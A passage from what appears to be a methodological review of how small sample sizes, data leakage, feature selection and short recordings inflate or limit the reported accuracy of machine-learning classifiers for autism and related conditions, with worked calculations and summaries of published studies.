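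Using 50 random splits instead of holding out one case at a time reduced the errors only slightly. The usual error bars, calculated from the spread of results across the parts of a cross-validation, were also too short, at no more than about 0.7 of their proper length. The parts share most of their training data, so their results are not independent. *Validating the Validation* (2019) repeated the simulation for the AUC and found that the error bars were often too optimistic there as well.

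Large errors also make researchers more likely to find a good result by luck. Varoquaux took brain scans of one person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so the expected accuracy was 50%. He tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings. With all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%, but with four sessions, one combination reached 71%.

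In properly run small studies, sampling errors average out across all the studies carried out, but if journals mostly publish the good results, the published accuracy figures will be too high on average. In the reviews of brain-imaging research that Varoquaux combined, smaller studies did tend to report higher accuracy, though he notes that this could also be because larger samples are more varied and so harder to classify.

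### A different training sample gives a different model

The uncertainty in an accuracy figure comes from the choice of training participants as well as test participants, because a different training group would have produced a different classifier. Even a perfect test of one finished classifier cannot show how well the same method would have worked with other training participants.

Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, measured this effect for models that predict complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy. They drew 1,000 training samples from a large synthetic dataset, trained a model on each and tested every model on the same 100,000 simulated women. Because the test set was so large, nearly all the variation in results came from training. The best possible AUC was 0.76. The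 ranges in the table cover 95% of the models.

| Method | AUC, trained on 75 women | AUC, trained on 456 women |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.60 to 0.73 | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.58 to 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.70 |

With data from 75 women, the same method and the same nine predictors could produce a fairly good model or a poor one. More data narrowed the range and raised average performance, but the forest with deep trees was still well below the best possible AUC with 456 women.

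The results for individuals varied much more. With 75 training participants, the risks that the logistic regression models gave the same woman spanned 66 percentage points on average. With 456, they still spanned 25 points. Two classifiers with similar published accuracy might therefore disagree about the same child. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of blood clots in the leg, also found that models with similar overall performance made very different predictions for individuals.

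*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* also gives a short example of calculating training set size. For a logistic regression with six predictors, an expected AUC of 0.81 and clots in 18% of patients, the minimum was 266 participants, 48 of them with a clot. That calculation doesn't carry over directly to a neural network that learns from video. The framework by Riley and colleagues can be used with any method, because researchers simulate the whole training procedure at several sample sizes and measure how much performance is lost at each.

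### Comparing two models on the same children

Natraj and colleagues tested three models on the same 80 children. The combined model used the video network's answer when that network was more than 60% confident, and the audio network's answer otherwise.

| Model | Correct (of 80) | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 64 | 80.0% | 70% to 87% |
| Audio | 63 | 78.8% | 69% to 86% |
| Combined | 66 | 82.5% | 73% to 89% |

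The best and worst models are three children apart. (The abstract gives the combined model a sensitivity of 0.861 and a precision of 0.775, but the full results have these the other way round. The model found 31 of the 40 autistic children, or 77.5%.)

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether one model is better than another, because they don't account for the fact that both models were tested on the same children. A paired test, such as McNemar's test, uses only the children whom one model got right and the other got wrong, since children who are easy or hard for both models don't help to tell them apart. If the models are equally good, each model is equally likely to be the one that was right about any child the test uses.

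Natraj and colleagues give enough figures to compare their video and audio networks child by child. Both networks classified 54 children correctly and seven incorrectly. Only the video network classified another ten correctly, and only the audio network classified another nine correctly. Those 19 children are split as evenly as possible, so there is no evidence that either network is better. The split would have had to be at least 15–4, a difference of almost 14 percentage points in accuracy, to reach the usual 5% significance level.

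The combined model classified two more children correctly than the video model alone. Even if it corrected two of the video model's mistakes and made no new ones, the p-value would be 0.5, the same as the chance that two coin tosses match. Natraj and colleagues acknowledge that combining the models did not significantly improve accuracy.

Comparing two models child by child can also reveal a difference that isn't clear from their separate intervals. Suppose one model gets 64 of 80 children right, and another gets the same 64 right plus eight more. Their intervals, 70% to 87% and 81% to 95%, overlap. But the second model is right in all eight cases where the two disagree, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the models were equally good. Others can make this comparison when researchers publish each model's answer for each participant.

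### How many participants a test needs

Most AI prediction studies give no reason for their sample size, according to *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility* (2025). For a test of a finished model, the calculation is short. Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for a 95% interval no more than 10 points wide, which means a margin of ±5 points. If S is the expected sensitivity and φ is the share of participants who are autistic, the total number of participants needed is

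N = S(1 − S) / (SE² × φ)

where SE, the target standard error, is the width of the interval divided by 2 × 1.96. For a width of 0.1, SE is 0.0255. With a sensitivity of 80%, S(1 − S) is 0.16, and 0.16/0.0255² comes to about 246 autistic participants. Specificity has the same formula with 1 − φ in place of φ, so a specificity of 80% needs 246 non-autistic participants as well. A study with equal groups therefore needs 492 people. In a clinic where only a third of the people referred turn out not to be autistic, it would have to recruit about 738 to include enough of them.

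The number of participants needed to test a classifier doesn't depend on the kind of model. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* points out that a validation study takes the model as fixed, so its complexity is irrelevant. A neural network with millions of parameters needs no more test participants than a rule with four features, although it may need far more training data.

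A classifier that gives families a probability needs a larger test. If it gives many children a 70% chance of being autistic, about 70% of them should turn out to be autistic, a property called calibration. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculated how many patients they would need to test a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They needed 347 patients to estimate the AUC to within ±0.05, but 949 to check calibration, about 408 of whom would deteriorate. When they simulated tests of 100 patients using a perfectly calibrated model, the observed risk among patients with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%. A test that small could therefore make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

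By rule of thumb, a test group should include at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider these numbers only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the people it is for. Even 100 is more than twice the number of people in each of Natraj and colleagues' test groups.

### What a small pilot can establish

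A pilot with 20 or 40 people is often the only affordable way to start, because ADOS-2 sessions take a lot of examiners' time and funders are unlikely to pay for 492 participants to test an idea that may not work.

A pilot that size can distinguish between possible answers that are far apart. The interval for the accuracy of Kojovic and colleagues' classifier runs from 70% to 88%, which excludes 50%, so the recordings contained something that distinguished the two groups. A pilot can also show that an idea isn't good enough. If a classifier finds only 10 of 20 autistic participants, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 30% to 70%, and a team that needs 90% can stop there. Even fewer participants can reveal practical problems, such as software that keeps losing track of a child who crawls under the table.

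Riley and colleagues suggest using a pilot to find out how a model's predicted probabilities are distributed, which affects how many people the main test needs. They add that the pilot data can still count towards the final validation sample. This works only if the researchers haven't used those participants to train or adjust the model.

Planning the main study around the pilot's accuracy alone is risky. A team that expects a sensitivity of 80% needs 246 autistic participants for a margin of ±5 points, but it needs 323 if the pilot's result was too high by chance and the true figure is 70%. A pilot of 40 people is also too small to show which of two similar models is better, or whether specificity is nearer 65% or 85%. Varoquaux recommends that teams pool their data to get larger samples, which would be easier if they filmed the same activities and recorded the same information about participants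 in their pilots.

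## How model selection and shared data inflate accuracy

The errors in this section, unlike sampling error, nearly always make a classifier look better than it is. They come from how researchers develop and test a model, and most are larger in small samples.

Overfitting happens when a model learns accidental details of its training examples that don't hold for other people. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, demonstrated it with ten made-up data points, five in each of two groups, with two random numbers as features. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a program that draws a boundary between two groups, on eight of the points. It classified over 80% of those eight correctly, though the features were unrelated to the groups. On the other two points, its accuracy was 50%. When they trained it on all ten points,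 its accuracy on those same two was 81%. These figures are averages over 1,000 repetitions with new random numbers.

A published accuracy is too high if information about the test data reached the model during its development, which is called leakage. Overfitting alone doesn't have this effect, because the accuracy measured on new participants already reflects it. Few researchers would knowingly train a model on the test participants. Leakage more often happens in a step that doesn't feel like training, such as deciding which features to keep.

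### Choosing features from noise

Suppose a researcher has 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic participants and 50 features, all of them random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and unrelated to autism. The group averages on each feature still differ by chance, with a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32. The researcher compares the groups and keeps the ten features with the largest gaps, which are about 0.55 on average. Cross-validation starts only after this selection, with 36 participants for training and four for testing each time.

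By this point the damage is done. If the autistic group averages 0.55 higher on some feature, that average includes the autistic participants who are about to be held out, so they will tend to score higher on it too. A very simple classifier could add up the ten features, reversing the sign of any on which the autistic group scored lower. The groups' totals would differ by about 10 × 0.55 = 5.5, and individual totals would have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2. With the threshold halfway between the groups, the expected accuracy is

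Φ(5.5 / (2 × 3.2)) = 81%

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. On new people, the same classifier would be right half the time. The table repeats this approximate calculation for other sample sizes.

| Participants | Average gap in the ten chosen features | Cross-validated accuracy | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.78 | 89% | 50% |
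| 40 | 0.55 | 81% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.35 | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 57% | 50% |

If the researcher chose the ten features using only the 36 training participants, and repeated the choice for each split, the gaps would appear in the training data but not in the four people held out. The cross-validated accuracy would then be about 50%, as it should be.

*Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* describes a study that identified depression from brain scans with 92% accuracy, but had selected its features using the whole dataset, including the test data. Yu and colleagues' gaze classifier had only four features, so there was little opportunity for this error.

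### A survey and a simulation

Vabalas and colleagues suspected that such mistakes were affecting autism research in general. They found 55 studies, published up to April 2019, that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people and reported an accuracy. Most used brain imaging, and the median sample was 80 participants. The smaller studies tended to report much higher accuracy. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so the logarithm of sample size accounted for 49% of the variance in accuracy.

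The correlation between sample size and reported accuracy was −0.64 in the 41 brain-imaging studies and −0.90 in a mixed group of nine others. It was −0.61 in the five movement studies, too few for statistical significance. In all three groups, larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, even though a classifier should do better with more people to learn from.

To find out whether faulty testing could inflate accuracy, Vabalas and colleagues simulated samples of 20 to 1,000 participants with 50 random features each. They trained two classifiers on these samples, logistic regression with ten selected features and an SVM with whichever set of features performed best. For each classifier, they tuned the settings and estimated the accuracy, repeating this 50 times at each sample size. They compared five procedures that used different participants to select features and tune settings.

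| Procedure | Participants used to choose features | Participants used to tune settings | Accuracy on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | All | All | Well above 50% in small samples, still above it at 1,000 |
| Partly nested | All | Training only | Above 50% at every sample size |
| Partly nested | Training only | All | Above 50% at 56% of sample sizes for the SVM, 2% for logistic regression |
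| Nested cross-validation | Training only | Training only | About 50% |
| One held-out test group | Training only | Training only | About 50% |

Choosing features on the whole sample inflated accuracy far more than tuning on it did. Vabalas and colleagues caution that this may not hold for models that rely less on feature selection.

They use "ordinary cross-validation" to mean choosing features and settings with everyone's data and then cross-validating the result. Cross-validation doesn't have this bias when the features and settings were fixed before anyone saw the data.

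With the sample size fixed at 100, increasing the number of random features from 20 to 200 increased the bias. Trying more settings also increased the bias for the SVM, but not for logistic regression. The ratio of features to participants predicted well how much accuracy would be inflated. This is a concern for video studies because software can easily compute hundreds of features from one recording.

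They then gave ten of the 50 features a real difference of half a standard deviation between the groups. Accuracy from nested cross-validation rose with sample size, as expected, and levelled off at about 77% with roughly 700 participants. Ordinary cross-validation gave higher figures at every sample size, and below 60 participants it often gave 100%. The inflation was smaller than with pure noise, so a strong real signal reduces it somewhat.

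### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation puts one cross-validation inside another. The inner one makes the choices and the outer one tests them. With ten parts, it goes like this:

1. Divide the participants into ten groups, keeping everything recorded from one participant in the same group.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Using only the other nine groups, rescale the features, choose which to keep and tune the settings. Compare settings by a second cross-validation within these nine groups.
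4. Train a model with those choices on all nine groups.
5. Classify the participants in the group set aside.
6. Discard the model and all the choices, set aside the next group and return to step 3. Stop when each group has served once as the test group.
7. Average the ten results.

The result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including feature selection. The ten models may well use different features, and a clinic would get none of them. The researchers build the clinic's model by running steps 3 and 4 once more on all the participants.

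The main drawback of nested cross-validation is computing time. Vabalas and colleagues compared 49 combinations of SVM settings using ten-part inner cross-validation, which takes 490 rounds of training for each outer group and 4,900 in all. This is manageable for a table of features from a few dozen people, but it can be a burden for a large neural network trained on video.

Georgescu, Koehler and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning to Study Social Interaction Difficulties in ASD*, applied the method to video. They filmed 58 adults, half of them autistic, talking in pairs, and measured how closely each person's head and body movements were coordinated. Four five-minute conversations gave 4,016 features per participant. That is about 69 times the number of participants, so many features could match the diagnosis by chance. They condensed and rescaled the features inside the folds and reported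 an accuracy of 75.9%. The classifier correctly identified 28 of the 29 autistic adults but only 16 of the 29 others.

Leakage may remain even there. Georgescu and colleagues describe shuffling individual participants, rather than pairs, before dividing them into training and test sets. How a person moves in conversation depends partly on the other person, so the two sets aren't fully independent if a pair is split between them.

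Nested cross-validation can't prevent inflated accuracy when a researcher sees a disappointing result, changes the features and reruns the whole analysis. It also doesn't remove cues, such as the recording site, that are present in both the training and test data.

### Clips of one participant on both sides

Step 1 of the procedure matters most when each participant contributes many clips. In Lin and colleagues' data, an average session gives about 170 clips. If researchers randomly assigned a fifth of all clips to the test set, every child would almost certainly have clips in both the training and test sets.

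If researchers assigned the label "autistic" by coin toss, a neural network could still reach nearly 100% accuracy when the training and test sets contained clips of the same people. It would only have to recognise each face and repeat the label it learned for that person. If the data were split by participant, so that no one appeared in both sets, its accuracy would be about 50%.

The label-shuffling test can detect this problem only if researchers shuffle the labels by participant. The network that recognises faces will then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, which shows that something is wrong.

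Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) report in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* that Bäckström and colleagues measured the effect in brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. Many people in the dataset had been scanned more than once, and splitting it by image gave an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than splitting it by person. The difference could well be larger for video clips, since neighbouring clips from one session resemble each other more than scans taken at different times, but it will depend on how easily the model can recognise a person.

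A related mistake is to add altered copies of the images before splitting the dataset. A clip can then end up in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. Wen and colleagues call this a late split, and they also use the term for selecting features on the whole dataset.

Researchers can avoid these problems without special techniques. *CGM* (2026), which describes a classifier for repetitive movements in autism, divided 116 clips into five parts so that no participant appeared in more than one, and used the same division for every version of the model. It also reduced frame-by-frame measurements to one value per clip before running statistical tests.

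### Looking at the same test data again

A test group is independent only if nobody uses its results to make decisions about the model. If researchers test ten versions of a model on the same 20 people and publish the best, they have used those people to choose the model, even though none of them was in the training data. Wen and colleagues guarded against this in their comparison of Alzheimer's classifiers by not using the test sets until the end of peer review.

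Reusing a dataset across several papers can also inflate accuracy. De Giacomo, Palmieri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning and deep learning applied to EEG and fNIRS*, reviewed 27 autism studies that measured brain activity, either electrically (EEG) or from blood oxygen with near-infrared light (fNIRS). Seven of the papers they list have overlapping research teams and samples of 25 autistic and 22 typically developing children of the same average age, so they probably studied the same 47 children. Each paper uses a different model or measure, and the accuracies range from 92.2% to 97.8%. If the children are the same, these results are evidence about one small group rather than seven independent confirmations, and the later teams could know from earlier papers what had worked on that group.

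Wang, Luo and Wen (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, pooled 26 studies and got a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 86.8%. To estimate the effect of shared data on these results, they kept only one study from each set with overlapping participants. With the remaining 21 studies, sensitivity fell to 87.0% and specificity to 84.1%.

Reviewers can also add bias by taking the best of several models from each study. Wang and colleagues had to do this for three studies that named no main model, and excluding those three lowered the pooled specificity to 82.9%. Nearly the whole drop comes from one of them, a very large study of classifiers built from ADOS items, since leaving out that study alone lowers specificity to 83.0%. The drop is therefore probably not due to choosing the best models.

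### A careful study of 44 adults

A year after their simulations, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2020) followed their own advice in *Applying Machine Learning to Kinematic and Eye Movement Features*. They asked 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults to watch videos of a hand moving between points and then copy the movement. A sensor on the index finger recorded participants' movements as they copied, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked during the video. Each set of trials gave 120 movement features and 48 eye features.

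The researchers developed the models on 30 participants, using nested cross-validation, and held out the other 14 for a final test. They also wanted the selected features to stay the same when the sample changed slightly. Their new method ranked features by how much the two groups differed on them, took the top ten and measured the accuracy of a model using those ten. It then moved those features slightly up the ranking if accuracy was above 50% and slightly down if it was below. It repeated this until it had selected the same ten features from every part of the data 100 times in a row.

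| Features | Accuracy in development (30 people) | Accuracy in final test (14 people) | Sensitivity in final test | Specificity in final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand movement | 85% | 73% | 88% | 59% |
| Eye movement | 83% | 70% | 43% | 97% |
| Both | 84% | 78% | 57% | 99% |

Nested cross-validation is supposed to give an unbiased estimate, but the new method's accuracy fell by 6 to 13 points between development and the final test. The likely reason is that the method adjusted its feature ranking according to accuracy in the outer folds, so those folds helped choose the features and the cross-validation was no longer truly nested. With a plain, unadjusted ranking, the development and test figures were much closer, at 66% and 68% for hand movement and 75% and 73% for both kinds of feature together. The new method may still be the better one, since it did as well or better in the final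 test on two of the three sets of features. But its development figures were too high, which showed only when it was tested on the 14 held-out people.

The final test also has weaknesses. It included only 14 people, so an accuracy of 78% means about 11 were classified correctly, with a 95% interval from 52% to 92%. Vabalas and colleagues also report 33 different accuracies on these same 14 people, for different combinations of features, instructions and selection methods. If 33 independent classifiers guessed at random, there would be a 62% chance that at least one got 11 or more right. These 33 were closely related, so the real chance is lower, and the researchers had predicted beforehand which instructions would work best. Still, they calculated the p-value for each result as if it were the only one.

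Missing values, which made up 2.3% of the movement data and 7.0% of the eye data, raise a smaller doubt. The researchers filled them with "group means". If these were averages for the participant's own diagnostic group, the filled-in values contain some information about the diagnosis, even in the test data. Using an average over all the training participants would avoid this.

It remains one of the more trustworthy small studies in the field, largely because it reports enough for others to find these problems.

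### Which behaviours matter

Researchers often want to know which features a classifier uses, because a feature that separates the groups might point to a behaviour that clinicians should watch for. That conclusion is only safe if a classifier trained on another sample would use the same features.

Vabalas and colleagues measured this with Kuncheva's index. If a method picks k features out of l, and two of its selections have r features in common, the index is

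(r × l − k²) / (k × (l − k))

The index is 1 when the two selections are identical and 0 when they overlap only as much as random picks would. Two random picks of ten features out of 120 would share fewer than one on average. For hand movement, the index averaged 0.66 over all pairs of folds with the plain ranking, which corresponds to about seven shared features out of ten. With mRMR, a more elaborate method that avoids picking features that resemble each other, it averaged 0.21, or fewer than three out of ten.

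Those selections came from overlapping data, since with 30 participants in ten folds, any two training sets of 27 people have 24 in common. Replacing three people changed most of the features that mRMR chose. With entirely new participants, the lists would probably have differed even more.

Selecting different features on different training sets doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, because related features can stand in for one another. Suppose that people who look at the examiner less also look away more often. A classifier might use total looking time when trained on one sample and the number of glances away when trained on another, with the same accuracy. One paper would then report that total looking time distinguishes autistic people and another that the number of glances away does, but neither would have shown that its feature matters more.

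The new method scored 1 on the index, but it was set to stop at that score, so the score alone is weak evidence. It also gave consistent features in ten random subsamples, but these all came from the same participants. Earlier experiments, separate from the classifier, provide better support. They found that autistic adults copy the height of unusually high hand movements less closely, and seven of the ten movement features came from trials in which the video showed such movements.

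Differences between group averages can be just as unstable. In *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, researchers drew many subsamples of different sizes from a large EEG dataset. For autism and ADHD, the median feature needed about 480 participants before 95% of subsamples showed a significant difference. EEG studies often have 20 to 30 people per group. The researchers warn against treating 480 as a required minimum because it depends on their dataset. Video features may also behave differently. Still, a list of "most important behaviours" from 40 participants is best treated as ideas to test on other people.

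### Other reasons why small studies score higher

The simulations show that leakage can produce higher accuracy in small studies, but the correlation of −0.70 in the survey has at least two other possible explanations.

One reason small studies can report higher accuracy is that their samples are more uniform. In *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, Schnack and Kahn (2016) looked at studies that identified schizophrenia from brain scans. Small studies reached accuracies of 90% or more, but the highest accuracies fell steadily as groups grew beyond 50 people, and were below 70% for groups of more than 150. Schnack and Kahn argue that a small study can recruit people of similar age and with similar symptoms from one area, while a large one has to take a wider range.

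In their model, accuracy is Φ(d/2), where d is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. An accuracy of 85% in a uniform group therefore means that d is 2.07. If a second subgroup of patients shares only a fraction f of the informative features with the first, training and testing on the mixture multiplies d by √((1 + f)/2), while applying the first classifier unchanged to the second subgroup multiplies it by f. When f is one half, accuracy falls to about 82% in the mixture and 70% in the second subgroup. The original 85% is therefore correct only for people like those in the study. More subgroups would lower the accuracy further.

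In autism research on movement, small studies that used nested cross-validation seem to report lower accuracy than other small studies, so uniform samples don't seem to be the whole explanation for high scores. Vabalas and colleagues list earlier studies with 20 to 82 participants and accuracies of 86.7% to 100%. As far as they know, none of these kept training and validation data fully apart. Their own first nested study reached 71% with 46 participants, and Georgescu and colleagues reached 75.9% with 58. The tasks and ages differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the method of testing accounts for a good part of the gap.

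Selective publication may also inflate reported accuracy, because good results are published more often than poor ones. Suppose many teams each test a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% on 40 people, and only results of at least 75% are published. The average published accuracy will be about 78%, even though no team did anything wrong. Large studies are less affected because their results vary less, and researchers who have spent years on one will usually publish it whatever the result.

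The usual check is a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its size. If small studies with poor results are missing, the plot is asymmetric. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports a significantly asymmetric plot for brain-scan studies of psychosis. In autism the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found no significant asymmetry in their 26 studies, but strong asymmetry in the 21 with independent data, where smaller studies did better. Among the 16 studies with a clearly defined reference standard, larger studies did better, though not significantly.

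Even a clearly lopsided plot couldn't settle the matter, because leakage also raises the results of small studies most and would produce the same shape. All three causes probably contribute to the correlation. Separating them would require reanalysing the original data from many small studies, including unpublished ones, with nested cross-validation.

### How common the faults are

These faults were already common before 2020. Wen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on Alzheimer's disease and found clear or possible leakage in more than half. Kapoor and Narayanan later collected reports of leakage in at least 294 papers from 17 fields, a count that *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites.

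Recent reviews suggest that these problems persist in autism research. De Giacomo and colleagues found that several of their 27 studies, published between 2019 and 2024, split the data by sample, so one person's data could be in both the training and test sets. Only a few used nested cross-validation or split the data by participant. The average accuracy was 93.4%, while the two studies listed as using nested cross-validation reported about 88% each. Those two had different aims from most of the others, so the gap is only weak evidence of inflated accuracy.

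Wang and colleagues rated 18 of their 26 studies at high risk of bias in how researchers had developed and tested the model, often because it had no independent evaluation. The design of these studies left room for bias, though their reported accuracy may still be correct. The 26 were also the better-documented part of the literature, since the reviewers had already excluded six reports that counted images, signal segments or sessions instead of people, and seven more from which they couldn't work out reliable results per participant.

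Parkinson's disease research, which also relies heavily on recordings of movement and speech, has similar problems. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, assessed 264 studies with a median accuracy of 95.3%. They rated 98.1% of the studies at high risk of bias, and still rated 81.4% that way when they did not count the lack of external validation.

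The test set may also not be independent of the training set in a public dataset with a ready-made split. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) reports this problem in 41 of 128 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare classifiers of time series, such as movement signals. Some had exact copies of the same series in both sets, and one dataset for recognising hand movements had all five of its participants in both.

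## What short recordings and automatic features can measure

A study with hundreds of participants and no leakage can still produce a poor classifier if its features are poor. Five minutes of play may not show how a child usually behaves, and the software that turns video into numbers makes mistakes. Both problems usually lower accuracy, but mistakes that affect one group more than the other can raise it.

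### Reliability and accuracy

Suppose a researcher measures how much of the time children look at an examiner, using five minutes of video from Monday and five from Thursday. If the children who look most on Monday also look most on Thursday, the measurement is reliable. Each score consists of the child's long-run average plus an error that belongs to that recording, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the long-run averages:

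reliability = variance of averages / (variance of averages + variance of errors)

Reliability is 0 if the scores are all error and 1 if they contain none. Researchers usually estimate it as the correlation between the scores from two recordings, which equals the reliability when the errors in the recordings are independent and equally large.

A feature can be reliable without making a classifier accurate. Height has a reliability close to 1, because a tape measure gives nearly the same result every time, but nobody could diagnose autism from it. Low reliability still limits accuracy, because a classifier can't make good use of a number that changes from one recording to the next for the same person.

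### How much longer recordings help

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain from averaging over more footage. If one recording has reliability r, the reliability of k times as much comparable footage is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If five minutes of footage gives a reliability of 0.5, then 20 minutes, which is four times as much, gives a reliability of (4 × 0.5)/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.8.

Error also makes the groups look more alike. It spreads out the scores within each group without changing the averages, so a true difference of d standard deviations shrinks to d√reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.71. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), so it falls from 0.76 to 0.69.

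| Footage | Reliability | Observed difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 10 minutes | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 20 minutes | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 40 minutes | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| No error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The first extra minutes help most. Going from 20 to 40 minutes adds only about one point to the AUC. This calculation requires the reliability within each group. Estimating it from a mixture of autistic and typically developing children gives a higher figure, because the difference between the groups adds to the variance of the averages.

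The formula also assumes that errors in different stretches of footage are independent, which is doubtful within one session, since a child who slept badly will be out of sorts throughout. Suppose a five-minute clip has a reliability of 0.5, and a quarter of its error variance comes from the day and the rest from those five minutes. Twenty minutes from one day would then have a reliability of 0.70, instead of the 0.80 given by the formula, and more filming that day could not raise it above 0.80. Four five-minute recordings from four different days would reach 0.80. A researcher who compared two clips from the same day would miss the problem, because their correlation would be 0.63, higher than the true reliability of 0.5.

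*Autism at a glance* (Hampton, Curtis and Roberts, 2019) tested how reliably raters could score two-minute clips of 60 toddlers: 20 autistic, 20 with developmental language disorder and 20 typically developing. Five raters watched each clip without pausing and scored the child on 11 items. A generalizability study, which divides the variance in scores into parts for the children, the raters, the situations and whatever remains, gave a reliability of 0.60 with one clip per child. With two clips, one of play with a parent and one of play with an unfamiliar adult, reliability was 0.73, close to the 0.75 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

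In an earlier step, 20 raters scored one clip from each child's ADOS session with a reliability of 0.95, and the estimated reliability for five raters was 0.82. These figures measure only how well raters agree about one clip. They don't account for how much a child's behaviour changes between situations, and adding raters would not address this variation.

The ratings separated autistic toddlers from the others with an AUC of 0.82. This is respectable because the autistic children had all passed an earlier screening test and were probably hard to recognise. But the scores also correlated at −0.59 with the number of different words a child used. Hampton and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may put too much weight on language. Adding raters or clips would also make any part of the score that reflects language more reliable.

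### Behaviour that a clip misses

Short clips are least reliable for measuring rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs at random moments, once every 20 minutes on average, the probability that a clip of t minutes misses it is e^(−t/20). This is 78% for five minutes, 61% for ten and 14% for 40. Repetitive movements often come in bursts, which makes them easier to miss. If the same number of movements came in groups of three, there would be one group an hour on average, and 92% of five-minute clips would have none.

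In *Semi‐Automated Multi‐Label Classification of Autistic Mannerisms by Machine Learning*, Lemler, Kleber and colleagues (2025) studied 12-minute play recordings of 52 autistic preschoolers. Only 22 flapped their arms or jumped in a way that the raters counted as a mannerism. A program that detected every such movement would therefore have found nothing in the recordings of the other 30, all of whom had a full clinical diagnosis.

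The researchers divided the footage into 15-frame sequences (0.6 seconds each), just 2% of which contained mannerisms. For training and testing, they kept 930 sequences with flapping or jumping and an equal number without. In every split, they put all of a child's sequences in either the training set or the test set. In children it had not been trained on, their neural network detected 39% of the sequences with flapping and 10% of those with jumping. Its accuracy for jumping was 75.8%, lower than the 79% it would have achieved by always answering "no jumping". Only ten children jumped, so the network had very few examples of how jumping varies between children.

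The network wrongly reported flapping in about 16% of sequences without it. If 2% of the sequences in whole recordings contained flapping, about one report in 20 would be correct, and a clinician would have to rule out the other 19.

Human raters also have trouble with some of these movements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two raters reached 0.89 for flapping but 0.16 for hand and finger mannerisms, which the researchers then left out. The comparison covered only four recordings, and the interval for the lower figure, −0.55 to 0.75, is too wide to show how well the raters agreed on those mannerisms.

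### Ten minutes of video and an expert

A program shouldn't be expected to find signs of autism that don't appear in a ten-minute video. In *Autism symptom presentation in toddlers during brief observations*, Gabrielsen (2012) tested how well autism experts do with ten minutes of video, and a team led by Gabrielsen published the findings in the journal *Pediatrics* in 2015. The study used two ten-minute videos of each child, taken from a diagnostic assessment, and included 42 children, 14 of them autistic, according to the autism news site Spectrum. The children were 15 to 33 months old, HealthDay reports. Licensed psychologists who did not know the diagnoses rated five kinds of behaviour, including play and response to name, according to CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia.

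The experts failed to refer 39% of the autistic children for an assessment. In an interview, *Pediatric Office Visits May Miss Autism Diagnosis*, Gabrielsen explained that on average 89% of the autistic toddlers' behaviour in the videos was typical. The experts could rewind the video and concentrate on one kind of behaviour at a time, which a doctor in a busy clinic can't do.

The 39% miss rate probably counts each video separately, because 11 of 28 videos is 39% and no whole number of children out of 14 gives that figure. Because the sample included only 14 autistic children, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

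The result makes high accuracy from a few minutes of play harder to believe without strong evidence. It doesn't set an upper limit for software, because a program can measure small movements that an expert would not notice, and these might differ between groups even while a child is behaving typically. Gabrielsen also found that standardised screening correctly identified more children than the experts' impressions did. Screening questionnaires have an advantage over any clip because they ask parents about months of behaviour.

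### Whole sessions and ten-minute segments

Kojovic and colleagues measured how accuracy on their 68 test children changed with recording length. They had trained the neural network on ADOS recordings of 68 other children, again half of them autistic. They used OpenPose to reduce everyone in the picture to a stick figure on a black background, and they removed the sound. The network gave each five-second segment a score from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged each child's scores, from about 512 segments, and classified the child as autistic if the average was above 0.5.

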